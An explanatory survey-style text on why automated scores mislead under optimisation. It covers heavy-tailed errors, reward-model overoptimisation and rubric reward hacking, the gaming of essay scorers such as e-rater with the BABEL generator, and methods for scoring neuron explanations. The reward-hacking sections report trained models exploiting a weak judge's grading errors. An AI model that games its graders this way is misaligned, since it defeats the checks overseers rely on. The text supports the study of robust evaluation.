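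Good overall agreement with the truth also doesn't guarantee good selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) imagines four answers to one prompt with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score in effect picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, even if it ranks answers to different prompts well. Similarly, a scorer that easily tells good explanations of one feature from bad explanations of another may be unable to choose among four explanations of the same feature.

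### When errors have heavy tails

The even split depends on the shape of the normal distribution, where extreme values become rare very quickly. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 are above five. A very high score is therefore most likely to combine fairly high accuracy with a fairly large error, because an extreme value of either alone would be rarer than that combination.

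A heavy-tailed distribution thins out much more slowly. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. This error has a smaller variance than the normal one, 0.75 instead of 1. But an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 explanations, while a normal accuracy above 10 practically never occurs. An explanation that scores 10 therefore most likely has ordinary accuracy and one enormous error. The table gives the average accuracy of explanations that reach a given score.

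| Score of at least | Average accuracy, normal error | Average accuracy, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |

When a score's error is heavy-tailed, mild selection on the score raises the average true value, but severe selection undoes the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the cases that pass falls back to the average for all cases as the required score rises without limit. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average for passing cases instead rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines whether over-optimisation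 is useless or harmful.

Most explanation scores have a maximum, such as 1 for a correlation or 10 for a judge's mark, so their errors cannot be heavy-tailed. The problem remains in practice if inaccurate explanations reach the maximum more often than accurate ones. A single phrase that always gets the maximum score would be enough to fill the top of the list with explanations that contain it.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier essay on the same mathematics, objected that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently on unfamiliar cases, not because of independent noise. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems not to hold in practice, and they show that without it, even light-tailed errors can make the highest scores misleading. For example, a scorer might mark very good and very bad explanations perfectly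 but make large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling explanations, because a large error is more common than outstanding quality.

### Training against a scorer

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as answers are optimised harder for a score. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and are widely used to train chatbots. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of them. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

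The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. When the researchers simply drew n answers and kept the one that the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed the curve

gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. At d = α/β it is back to zero, which means that all the selection has achieved nothing. This procedure involves no learning and no strategy, and Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Gaming evidently needs no intention.

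Independent, normally distributed error cannot produce such a fall, since it only makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, found scores that looked light-tailed, and concluded that the fall probably comes from dependence between error and true value.

More data raises the peak, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would multiply the gain by only about 1.4.

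The same effect appears when a language model grades answers against a rubric (a checklist of criteria), which is closer to how judges grade explanations. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a weaker judge to supply the training reward and a stronger judge to check the results. On one set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak while the weaker judge's score kept improving. A constant bias in the weaker judge would have kept the gap between the two scores the same, so the model must have been learning to exploit new errors in that judge's grading.

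*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors. At intervals during training, three stronger models checked whether the answers really met the criteria that the grader had newly credited. With a weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With a strong grader, the share did not rise, staying between 15 and 28 per cent. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In about a fifth of the wrong credits, the grader had checked only that the answer was on the right topic, not that it made the required claim. A judge with that weakness would give a vague explanation the same marks as a precise one.

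Even after a model was trained with the strong grader, only judges using the rubric preferred its answers; judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less correct and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar decline on criteria written by physicians, and changing the judge did not prevent it. Marking the criteria as one list, instead of adding up separate credits, recovered nearly 40 per cent of the loss.

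*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term reward hacking only when optimising a proxy that initially tracked true quality leaves true quality lower than before. This definition suits a developer deciding whether training did harm. It would exclude an explainer whose accuracy rose slightly while its scores rose sharply, even though most of the score increase would not be evidence of accuracy.

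## Automated essay scoring and the writers who fooled it

Machines have graded student essays since the 1960s, and researchers have been trying to fool them since at least 2001. Their attempts show what happens to automated scores when people write for the machine. Like explanation scoring, essay scoring has also moved from counting features of a text to using a language model to assign a score.

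### From counting words to prompting a language model

Ellis Batten Page, who developed automated essay scoring, coined the words "trin" and "prox" to explain its basic idea in a 1966 article. Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at MIT and a critic of machine scoring, quotes the passage in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020). A trin is an intrinsic quality that the tester cares about, such as good diction, and a prox is something countable that approximates it. A computer in 1966 could not tell whether a writer had chosen the right word, but it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones. Students with better diction probably use rarer words, so the count could serve as a prox for diction. In validity theory a trin is called a construct, and Perelman calls a prox a proxy.

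The best-studied descendant of Page's scorer is e-rater, which the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses on the TOEFL and the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. The software measures about a dozen features, including grammatical errors, sentence variety, rarity of vocabulary and average word length. According to Perelman, it measures organisation and development by the number of discourse elements (roughly, paragraphs) and their average length. It then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. ETS uses linear regression to find the weights that best reproduce the marks human raters gave to a large set of earlier essays.

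A much simpler scorer of the same type might use two features:

mark = 1 + 0.003 × (number of words) + 0.5 × (average letters per word − 3)

An essay of 400 words averaging 4.5 letters per word scores 1 + 1.2 + 0.75 = 2.95, and one of 950 words averaging 6 letters per word scores 1 + 2.85 + 1.5 = 5.35. The calculation does not use the meaning or order of the words.

Later scorers are neural networks that learn from marked essays which properties of a text to use. Many are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The newest approach gives a general-purpose language model the essay and the marking rubric and asks for a mark. The model can write a number, or software can average the possible marks, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it. If the model gives 30 per cent to a 3, 50 per cent to a 4 and 20 per cent to a 5, the essay gets 3.9. *Measuring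 What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) notes that such scorers often match human marks less well than specially trained transformers do. However, they need less training data and can give feedback that people can read.

Some test makers limit how a language model can affect a score. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes how the Duolingo English Test divides writing into sub-skills and lets a model's rating affect the total only through one of them. The company can then measure how much each sub-skill contributed to the total, which is much harder when one model reads the whole essay and returns a single number.

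### Agreement with human raters

The usual evidence for an essay scorer is that it agrees with people, and the usual measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / D₀

D is the average squared difference between the human mark and the machine mark for the same essay. D₀ is the same average taken over every possible pairing of a human mark with a machine mark, regardless of essay, so it represents agreement by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one.

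Kappa, like correlation, can be high even when a machine measures only length. In the earlier example of four explanations, people gave marks of 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a machine that measured only length gave 4, 4, 8 and 8. The two marks for each explanation differ by one point, so D is 1. The average squared difference over all sixteen possible pairings is 9, so kappa is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. The transformer scorers that Hemenway and Wolfe trained on school essays had kappas between about 0.78 and 0.89. Those values show close agreement with human markers, but a machine that measured only length could also reach them if length influenced the markers enough.

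Testers also report how often two marks fall within one point of each other, which is a weaker standard. A scorer that gave every essay a 4 would be within one point of every human mark from 3 to 5, but its kappa would be 0, because its marks would agree with the human marks just as often if they were shuffled among the essays.

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarizes an early ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students at 26 American colleges and universities. Two human raters were within one point of each other on 99 per cent of the essays, and e-rater was within one point of a human on 93 per cent. But e-rater gave fewer very high and very low marks than people did, which makes agreement within one point easier to reach.

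The study also compared the test marks with marks that trained raters gave to writing the students supplied from their undergraduate courses. The correlation was 0.31 for one human reader of the test essay, 0.38 for two and 0.24 for e-rater. Adding e-rater to one human reader raised the correlation only to 0.33, so adding a second human reader helped more. All the correlations are modest, partly because a timed essay and a term paper are different tasks, but they show e-rater's disadvantage more clearly than the agreement figures do.

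### Stumping e-rater

These students were just trying to get a good mark. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) instead asked specialists in writing, linguistics, language testing and software to write GRE essays that e-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers then marked the essays on the same six-point scale as e-rater.

The fullest non-ETS account of the results is *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), by the National Council of Teachers of English, which opposes machine scoring. The human readers still agreed with one another within a point on 92 per cent of the essays, but e-rater agreed with them that closely on only 65 per cent. It therefore differed from the readers by at least two points on more than a third of the essays, compared with about one in fourteen of the ordinary essays in the earlier study.

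Writers found it easier to raise a mark than to lower it. Some essays got the highest mark, 6, from e-rater but very low marks from the human readers. Writers succeeded by repeating whole paragraphs, or by using key phrases from the question while simply agreeing with the argument they were supposed to analyse. Varied sentence structure, sophisticated vocabulary and signposting phrases (Walsh and Ivan cite "on the other hand" and "in the final analysis") also helped.

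The essays that e-rater marked too low contained subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. The program counts features of the text, so it can miss a connection between paragraphs that isn't marked by a word like "however". Messick called this fault construct under-representation. The repeated paragraphs exploit construct-irrelevant variance.

The 65 per cent figure comes from a deliberate attack by experts, so it doesn't estimate how often e-rater misjudges ordinary candidates. Powers and colleagues concluded that ETS should not use e-rater without human scorers. *Stumping e-rater*, a later summary of the work by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), adds that newer versions flag repetitive essays and send them directly to human raters. In Wendler and Bridgeman's edited collection, Chelsea Ezzo and Brent Bridgeman wrote that ETS had changed or removed most of the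 mechanisms that let people fool the early version.

### Gibberish with top marks

That year, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), a program that writes meaningless essays. From one to three keywords, it produces several hundred words of grammatical-looking prose full of long, rare words. One of its sentences reads "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." The team based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's proxies. After four weeks of weekly meetings, BABEL was getting high marks from all four scoring systems they could access, including e-rater.

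Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. To reach that length, Perelman generated two essays from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together. Rewarding length also penalizes good short prose. Mark Shermis, an advocate of machine scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early systems, and it received only 2s and 3s.

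A BABEL essay is an unusually clear case of gaming because it has no ideas, so any mark above the lowest must come from something else. With an ordinary essay, a judge would have to separate how much of the mark was due to the writer's ideas and how much to the vocabulary. On the full GRE, unlike the practice site, a trained person also reads each essay. According to the ETS website, as Perelman quotes it, the final mark was the average of the human mark and e-rater's if the two closely agreed, and the average of two human marks if they did not.

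### ETS's detector

ETS responded with its own research. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 test questions and scored them with e-rater. The 2014 version gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. The 2016 version, which added measures of grammaticality and coherence, lowered many of the scores to 3 on three of the five writing tasks. Scores changed little on a fourth task and not at all on the fifth, in which candidates compare arguments from two sources. Perelman notes that almost all the essays on the fifth task still got a 5.

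Cahill and colleagues then built a detector for BABEL essays. They trained a standard classifier on e-rater's feature values for about 87,000 BABEL essays and 78,000 essays by real candidates, chosen so that e-rater's marks were similar in the two groups. The classifier made no mistakes on about 41,000 further essays.

The detector identified the nonsense essays using the same measurements that had given them high scores. On e-rater's measure of vocabulary, the BABEL essays and the real ones did not overlap. Real candidates never used so many rare words, but the regression gave more credit for rarer words, so it raised the BABEL essays' scores instead of flagging them. In this simple example of extremal Goodhart, the regression was fitted to human essays, in which rare words go with good writing, and then applied to texts far outside the range where that relationship held.

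A detector must also avoid flagging essays by honest candidates. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. Human raters had given 89 of those 90 a mark of 1 or less, or had declared them unscorable. In a high-stakes test, a flagged essay would go to another person, so a false alarm would do little harm.

Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist". Candidates cannot run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs, and Perelman says that test-preparation companies already teach such strategies. Cahill and colleagues agree that students are unlikely to produce pure BABEL text. They add that an essay with some nonsense among reasonable sentences would be harder to identify, but might also be less effective at fooling e-rater.

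The evidence is mixed on whether difficult vocabulary affects machine scores. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 ETS study that replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. The score did not change for 80 to 90 per cent of the essays. Perelman objects that 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay, far fewer than a well-coached student might use.

Perelman also cites a 2012 study of real candidates, in which ETS researchers found that e-rater marked one type of GRE essay from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. As one explanation, the researchers suggested that coaching schools teach students to memorise long passages. A human reader notices that such a passage is slightly off the topic, but e-rater gives it credit for grammar and organisation. Perelman suggests a second cause, that e-rater fails to detect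 many mistakes with "a" and "the". The data do not separate the two causes, but neither involves text that a BABEL detector would catch.

The detector therefore protects e-rater from one program and leaves the scoring rule as it was. Because it recognises the vocabulary of BABEL essays rather than their lack of meaning, a generator that used more ordinary words might get past it. Cahill and colleagues tried a more general measure of how closely the words in an essay are related in meaning. Pairs of words in BABEL essays were less related on average, and on four tasks the measure separated these essays from the others almost completely. The two groups overlapped considerably on the two-source task, which was also the task on which the newer e-rater had not lowered the marks.

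### Marks that should move and marks that should not

An essay scorer is overstable if it gives the same mark after a change that should affect the mark, such as the removal of all meaning. The opposite failure is oversensitivity, in which the scorer changes the mark when nothing relevant has changed.

A single scorer can easily be both overstable and oversensitive. The two-feature formula is overstable because it gives an essay the same mark when its words are put in random order. It is also oversensitive because pasting the 400-word essay in twice raises the mark from 2.95 to 4.15. Both faults occur because the formula depends on only two properties of the text. The mark stays the same when anything else changes, and it responds fully to any change in these two properties, whatever the reason for it.

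This also applies to neural scorers, even though nobody chose their features. Walsh and Ivan cite a 2025 experiment in which duplicating an essay's text changed a transformer's mark by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Hemenway and Wolfe tested how far countable properties could account for the marks of their six transformers. They described each essay with 61 measures, such as word length, variety of vocabulary and use of connecting words, and trained a second model to predict the transformer's mark from those measures alone. On essays it had not seen, the second model accounted for between 81 and 95 per cent of the variance in the transformer's marks.

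This means that the transformers' agreement with people on ordinary essays gives little reason to think they measure anything deeper. It does not prove that they count words, because better writers may differ both on all 61 measures and on the qualities that matter. The experiment also compared transformers that marked "Expression" with others that marked "Conventions", which includes grammar. Between 75 and 90 per cent of the twenty most important measures were the same for both, although their relative weights differed.

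A tester cannot predict a scorer's weaknesses from its design. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Higgins and Heilman attacked three open-source short-answer scorers by making answers longer, copying words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. The scorers' susceptibility varied greatly, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could have estimated it without running the attacks.

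Researchers test for overstability by making a text worse while keeping its surface the same, and for oversensitivity by changing the surface while keeping the substance. A scorer that gives every text a 4 passes the oversensitivity test perfectly, so a report that a scorer is "robust" means little unless the scorer also passes the overstability test.

### Language-model scorers in 2026

Walsh and Ivan ran both kinds of test on a recent system. It scores answers to a situational judgement test, in which students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and write what they would do. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family rate each answer for relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to settle the conflict. A regression then turns these ratings into a mark from 1 to 5. Spelling and style should not affect the mark. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real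 answers in various ways and scored them again.

| Change to the answers | Average mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added to name the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Sentence added to restate the scenario | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| 30 per cent of characters altered at random | 2.98 |
| 50 per cent of characters altered at random | 1.70 |
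| Answer moved to another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Repetition, which had beaten e-rater in 2001, now lowered the mark. Restating the scenario made answers 77 per cent longer but did not affect the mark. Spelling errors hardly changed marks until the text was barely legible. The stock sentence, which a student could memorise, raised marks a little. Part of that gain may be deserved, because the sentence has some relevant content.

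The last two rows test for overstability. The minimum mark is 1, and the original answers averaged 2.11 points above it. They kept about a third of those points (0.69) when they were attached to a question about a different skill, and about two thirds (1.38) when the new question was about the same skill. Some of the points kept within the same skill may be deserved, since good advice about one group project can suit another. But the result also suggests that an answer about collaboration in general could earn a decent mark on any question about collaboration.

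These results are encouraging, but the test was narrow. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that administers the assessment, and they examined only one system. The answers averaged 54 words, so duplication is easier to notice than in a long essay. They also chose their alterations in advance, whereas the BABEL team could keep changing its program until it got high marks. No experiment made a relevant answer subtly bad, for example by replacing sensible advice with harmful advice in the same tone.

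Huang and colleagues used language models' activations to test whether the models apply each criterion of a rubric separately. They studied 25 small open models that had not been trained to follow instructions, using answers from a Taiwanese test of academic English. They took 26 good answers and had another language model damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. For each quality, they subtracted the average activation for the damaged answers from the average for the originals to get a direction that represents, for example, better grammar. They then added a direction to the model's activations while it marked a damaged answer and measured how much the mark rose.

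If the model applied its criteria separately, the grammar direction should raise marks most for answers with damaged grammar. Directions for five of the six criteria raised marks, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect overall, and the direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect. But the matching direction beat a mismatched one by only 0.007 points, or about 2 per cent of its effect. This advantage was also about 2 per cent among the seven models that agreed best with human raters.

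The comparison does not settle whether the marks share a control, because a scorer that gave separate marks for grammar and vocabulary and added them up would also respond to a push on vocabulary when only the grammar was damaged. A second experiment gives better evidence of a shared control. Huang and colleagues removed the component that all the directions for a task had in common, and what remained raised the mark no more than a random push did. They point out that human raters may do something similar, since a good overall impression tends to lift every separate mark. The models were also weak scorers, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human marks, so larger models trained to follow instructions may behave differently. Still, the label on a mark, such as "argument", is not evidence that the scorer assessed that quality.

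Another way to improve scoring is to combine scorers. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*, applied eleven existing scorers, nine of them based on language models, to 668 student answers about medical topics. No single scorer was good enough, but a simple classifier that combined their outputs could sort the answers into two or three levels of performance much as human raters had. Scores for reasoning and content were the most useful. A combination is harder to fool if its members have different weaknesses. But because the classifier learned from human ratings, it would also learn any bias that the raters shared. A search through thousands of possible combinations can also favour some that score well by chance.

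### When the writer is a machine

Wide vocabulary and error-free sentences can serve as proxies for the quality of a student's exam essay because they take skill, and students who have that skill often have others. A language model produces fluent, well-organised prose whether or not the content is correct. A scorer trained on human essays may therefore overrate machine-written ones, even if nobody is trying to cheat.

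BABEL showed this with a crude generator. Walsh and Ivan's experiments allow a limited check with a modern one, GPT-5 mini, which they used to rewrite students' answers at different reading levels. Rewrites at about an American sixth- to eighth-grade level averaged between 3.05 and 3.10, compared with 3.11 for the students' own words. College-level rewrites averaged 3.22, and the simplest ones averaged 2.89. Machine wording alone did not generally raise scores, even though related models did the scoring. But the ideas still came from students, so the experiment does not show how the system would score an answer written entirely by a language model.

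The problem is worse for explanations of AI systems because they are nearly always machine-written. An explainer's false explanations are usually as fluent as its true ones, so a judge can infer very little from fluency about whether an explanation is true.

### Quality on the page and truth outside it

A reader can judge most of what an essay is marked on from the essay itself. Anyone who reads a page of BABEL's output can see that it is nonsense, so ETS's last resort of sending doubtful essays to a person works. This fails for an explanation if the person only reads it. "The word 'stop' after a negative contraction" and "the word 'start' after a negative contraction" are equally sensible phrases, and a reader can't tell from the wording which one fits the feature. A detector like ETS's would not help, because the two phrases have nearly the same vocabulary, length and grammar.

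Essay raters often ignore whether claims are true, even when it matters. NCTE complains that testers train human raters to score like computers, for example by telling them not to judge whether the information in an essay is accurate. A machine's agreement with such raters is no evidence that it can recognise a false claim. The medical answers that Baumartz and colleagues used are closer to explanations, because raters marked them against 160 specific criteria, such as whether the student had named at least one necessary examination. But those criteria exist because doctors already know which examinations are necessary, and nobody has a comparable list for what an activation means.

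A student sits an exam a few times and usually sees only the final mark, whereas an explainer in training can receive scores for many thousands of attempts and adjust after each batch. The explainer can therefore find weaknesses in the scorer that no student or coaching school would have the patience to look for.

Explanations are easier to score than essays in one respect, because a researcher can check an explanation's predictions against the feature's activations, which neither the explainer nor the scorer can change. The only measure of an essay's quality is its readers' judgement, so a dispute between e-rater and a human rater can only go to another human rater.

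## Scoring descriptions of neurons and features by prediction

Researchers usually score a description of a neuron or feature by how well a scorer can use it to predict activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant systems are the simulation method that OpenAI published in 2023 and EleutherAI's Delphi software, which relies on yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In both, the score depends on which passages researchers choose and what they ask the scorer to predict.

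### Simulation, token by token

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the original procedure. The OpenAI team ran GPT-2 on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activations. Their software rescaled the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10 and listed each token with its activation on a separate line. The list for a "don't stop" neuron, for example, might show 0 for "please", 0 for "don't" and 9 for "stop". GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron from this list.

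GPT-4 then acts as the scorer. It receives the description and new excerpts with the activations left blank. For each blank, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the software takes the weighted average as the prediction. If the scorer gives 50 per cent to 9, 30 per cent to 8 and 20 per cent to 0, the prediction is 6.9.

The software then calculates the Pearson correlation over all the tokens in all the excerpts:

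r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is the recorded activation of a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A scorer that predicts half the true activation everywhere gets a correlation of 1, so the score measures the pattern of firing but not its level. Because most units are inactive on most tokens, the score depends mainly on whether a few predicted peaks coincide with a few real ones.

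Access to token probabilities has influenced the choice of scorer. Filling in all the blanks at once requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to tokens in its prompt, and Paulo and colleagues note that companies selling the best closed models do not provide these. The alternative, predicting one token at a time, costs about five times as much. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which applied simulation to SAE features, used the weaker GPT-3.5 as its scorer because OpenAI's public interface gave probabilities for that model but not for GPT-4.

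That work also explains why the test mixes strong excerpts with random ones. Random excerpts alone would be preferable in a large enough sample, but ten excerpts hold only 640 tokens, which, if chosen at random, will probably include strong activations of only the most common features. Atkinson and Feucht's notes for a university class, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give another reason. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may have no simple explanation, and including its strongest excerpts shows how well the method might work if researchers solved that problem. The mixture therefore favours descriptions of a unit's strongest behaviour. OpenAI interpreted a score of 0.8 to mean only that the explanation accounts for most of what a neuron does when it is most active.

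Most neurons scored far below that. Chen calculated that GPT-4's published simulations of 400 neurons scored 0.160 on average, lower than the 0.227 scored by a rule that ignored the explanations.

### What a false claim costs

A simulation test rarely detects that a description is too broad, and lowers the score only slightly when it does. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing the error. A researcher would need about 700 random excerpts for an even chance of exposing it, and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

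Suppose "2001" does turn up. The neuron fires equally strongly on five tokens out of 640, and the scorer predicts those five and one more. With only two levels of activation, the correlation depends just on the counts:

r = (640 × 5 − 5 × 6) / √(5 × 635 × 6 × 634) ≈ 0.91

The half-false description loses only 0.09 and still scores well above 0.8. A description that claims too little loses more. If the neuron fires equally on both years and two of the five strongest excerpts contain "2001", a description that mentions only "2000" causes the scorer to miss two of the five peaks, and the correlation drops to 0.77. EleutherAI therefore calls simulation biased toward recall.

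### The 2023 audit

Huang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's real explanations for both kinds of error. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8, which belonged to the top 0.6 per cent of GPT-2's neurons by score. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. If the explanation was right, the neuron should fire on those words or phrases. The team also searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid.

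The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that the explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered 50 per cent of the text on which the neurons fired (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real explanations contained information, but they were often wrong about ordinary cases. A neuron that supposedly responded to "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, fired on "themselves" but not "herself".

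This method would reveal the error in "year 2000 and 2001". About half the phrases written to fit the description would contain "2001", and the neuron would not activate on them, so precision would be about 50 per cent however rare "2001" is in ordinary text.

Across the 300 explanations, the simulation score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1, so a score of 0.95 was no better a sign of accuracy than one of 0.82. This doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless in general, because every explanation in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations shrink when one of the measures hardly varies. The audit also counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a strict standard for explanations that GPT-4 wrote from only the strongest excerpts. Someone who wants to know only what drives a neuron hardest might accept lower recall. The low precision is harder to excuse, because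 the failures include ordinary examples of what an explanation describes, such as "Thursday" for days of the week.

### Detection and fuzzing

Newer scores give more weight to texts on which a unit is inactive. Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should work as a classifier that predicts whether a feature fires on a passage. A typical SAE feature fires on so few passages that recognising those where it is inactive matters more than predicting the strength of each activation.

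Detection is the yes-or-no test on whole passages. EleutherAI at first used fifty passages on which the feature fired, five from each tenth of its range of strength, and twenty random passages on which it did not fire. A scorer that accepts 40 of the 50 firing passages and rejects 19 of the 20 others has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.80 + 0.95), or 0.875. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) also reports balanced accuracy, with twenty passages of each kind.

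Van der Ben and colleagues report detection as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the share of all pairs of one firing and one silent passage in which the scorer rated the firing passage higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 here too. If the scorer answers only yes or no, the AUC equals the balanced accuracy. The two can differ when the scorer also gives its confidence, because the AUC depends only on how the scorer ranks the passages.

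In fuzzing, the scorer checks whether marked tokens fit the description. EleutherAI took seven passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range. It marked the tokens that activated the feature in five of them and random tokens that did not in the other two. Researchers again report balanced accuracy or AUC.

Neither test is much better than simulation at showing that the explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. If one passage in a thousand contains a "stop" on which the feature does not activate, the chance that twenty random passages include one is 2 per cent. In fuzzing, the wrong marks nearly always fall on words such as "my" or "Sunday", which the explanation correctly excludes. EleutherAI also found that its fuzzing scorer was very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were random.

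The two tests reveal different faults. Paulo and colleagues report that the explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is needed" as one of these verbs, but could not pick out the right passages because they occur almost everywhere. Another explanation, "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters", scored 0.97 in fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation. The scorer could easily recognise a marked link, but the description didn't specify which parts of the link the feature fires on.

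Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing scores and 0.44 for detection scores. In a separate comparison with human ratings of 81 explanations, the rank correlations were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The raters chose among four grades, from "not related" to a full description of the activation. None of the grades penalised an explanation for covering too much, so agreement with the raters does not show that a score would be lower for overly broad explanations.

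Harder silent passages would help, and EleutherAI proposed taking them from neighbouring features, whose directions are close to that of the feature under test. A neighbour of the "stop" feature might fire on "the bus stop", and a scorer using the broad explanation would wrongly predict that the "stop" feature fires there too. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant share of explanations did not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

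A language model can also write the test passages from the explanation, as in the work of Huang and colleagues. In the version used by He and colleagues, the model writes five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. The strongest activation in each text is then averaged within each group, and the two averages are compared. Given the explanation "the word 'stop'", the model may well write about a bus stop, which would show that the explanation is too broad. But given "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", it will write only "don't stop", the feature will fire every time, and the test will miss that it also fires after "won't". Generated passages therefore test precision but not recall, while simulation has the opposite weakness.

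### Purity

Van der Ben and colleagues also use purity, a score from the 2025 framework FADE. Purity measures whether a unit activates strongly only on the concept in its description. The scorer labels natural passages 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, and software ranks the passages by how strongly the unit activates on them. Purity is the average precision of this ranking. For each passage that shows the concept, the software calculates the share of passages up to that point in the ranking that show it, then averages these shares.

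Suppose three passages out of six show the concept, and they come first, second and fourth in the ranking. The average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92. If they come second, third and fifth, it is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.59. A unit with a second, undescribed use gets a low score, because passages that show that use rank high without showing the concept. Unlike balanced accuracy, purity has no fixed chance level, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of passages that show the concept. Researchers can therefore compare purity scores only if that share is similar.

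### What a unit responds to and what it does

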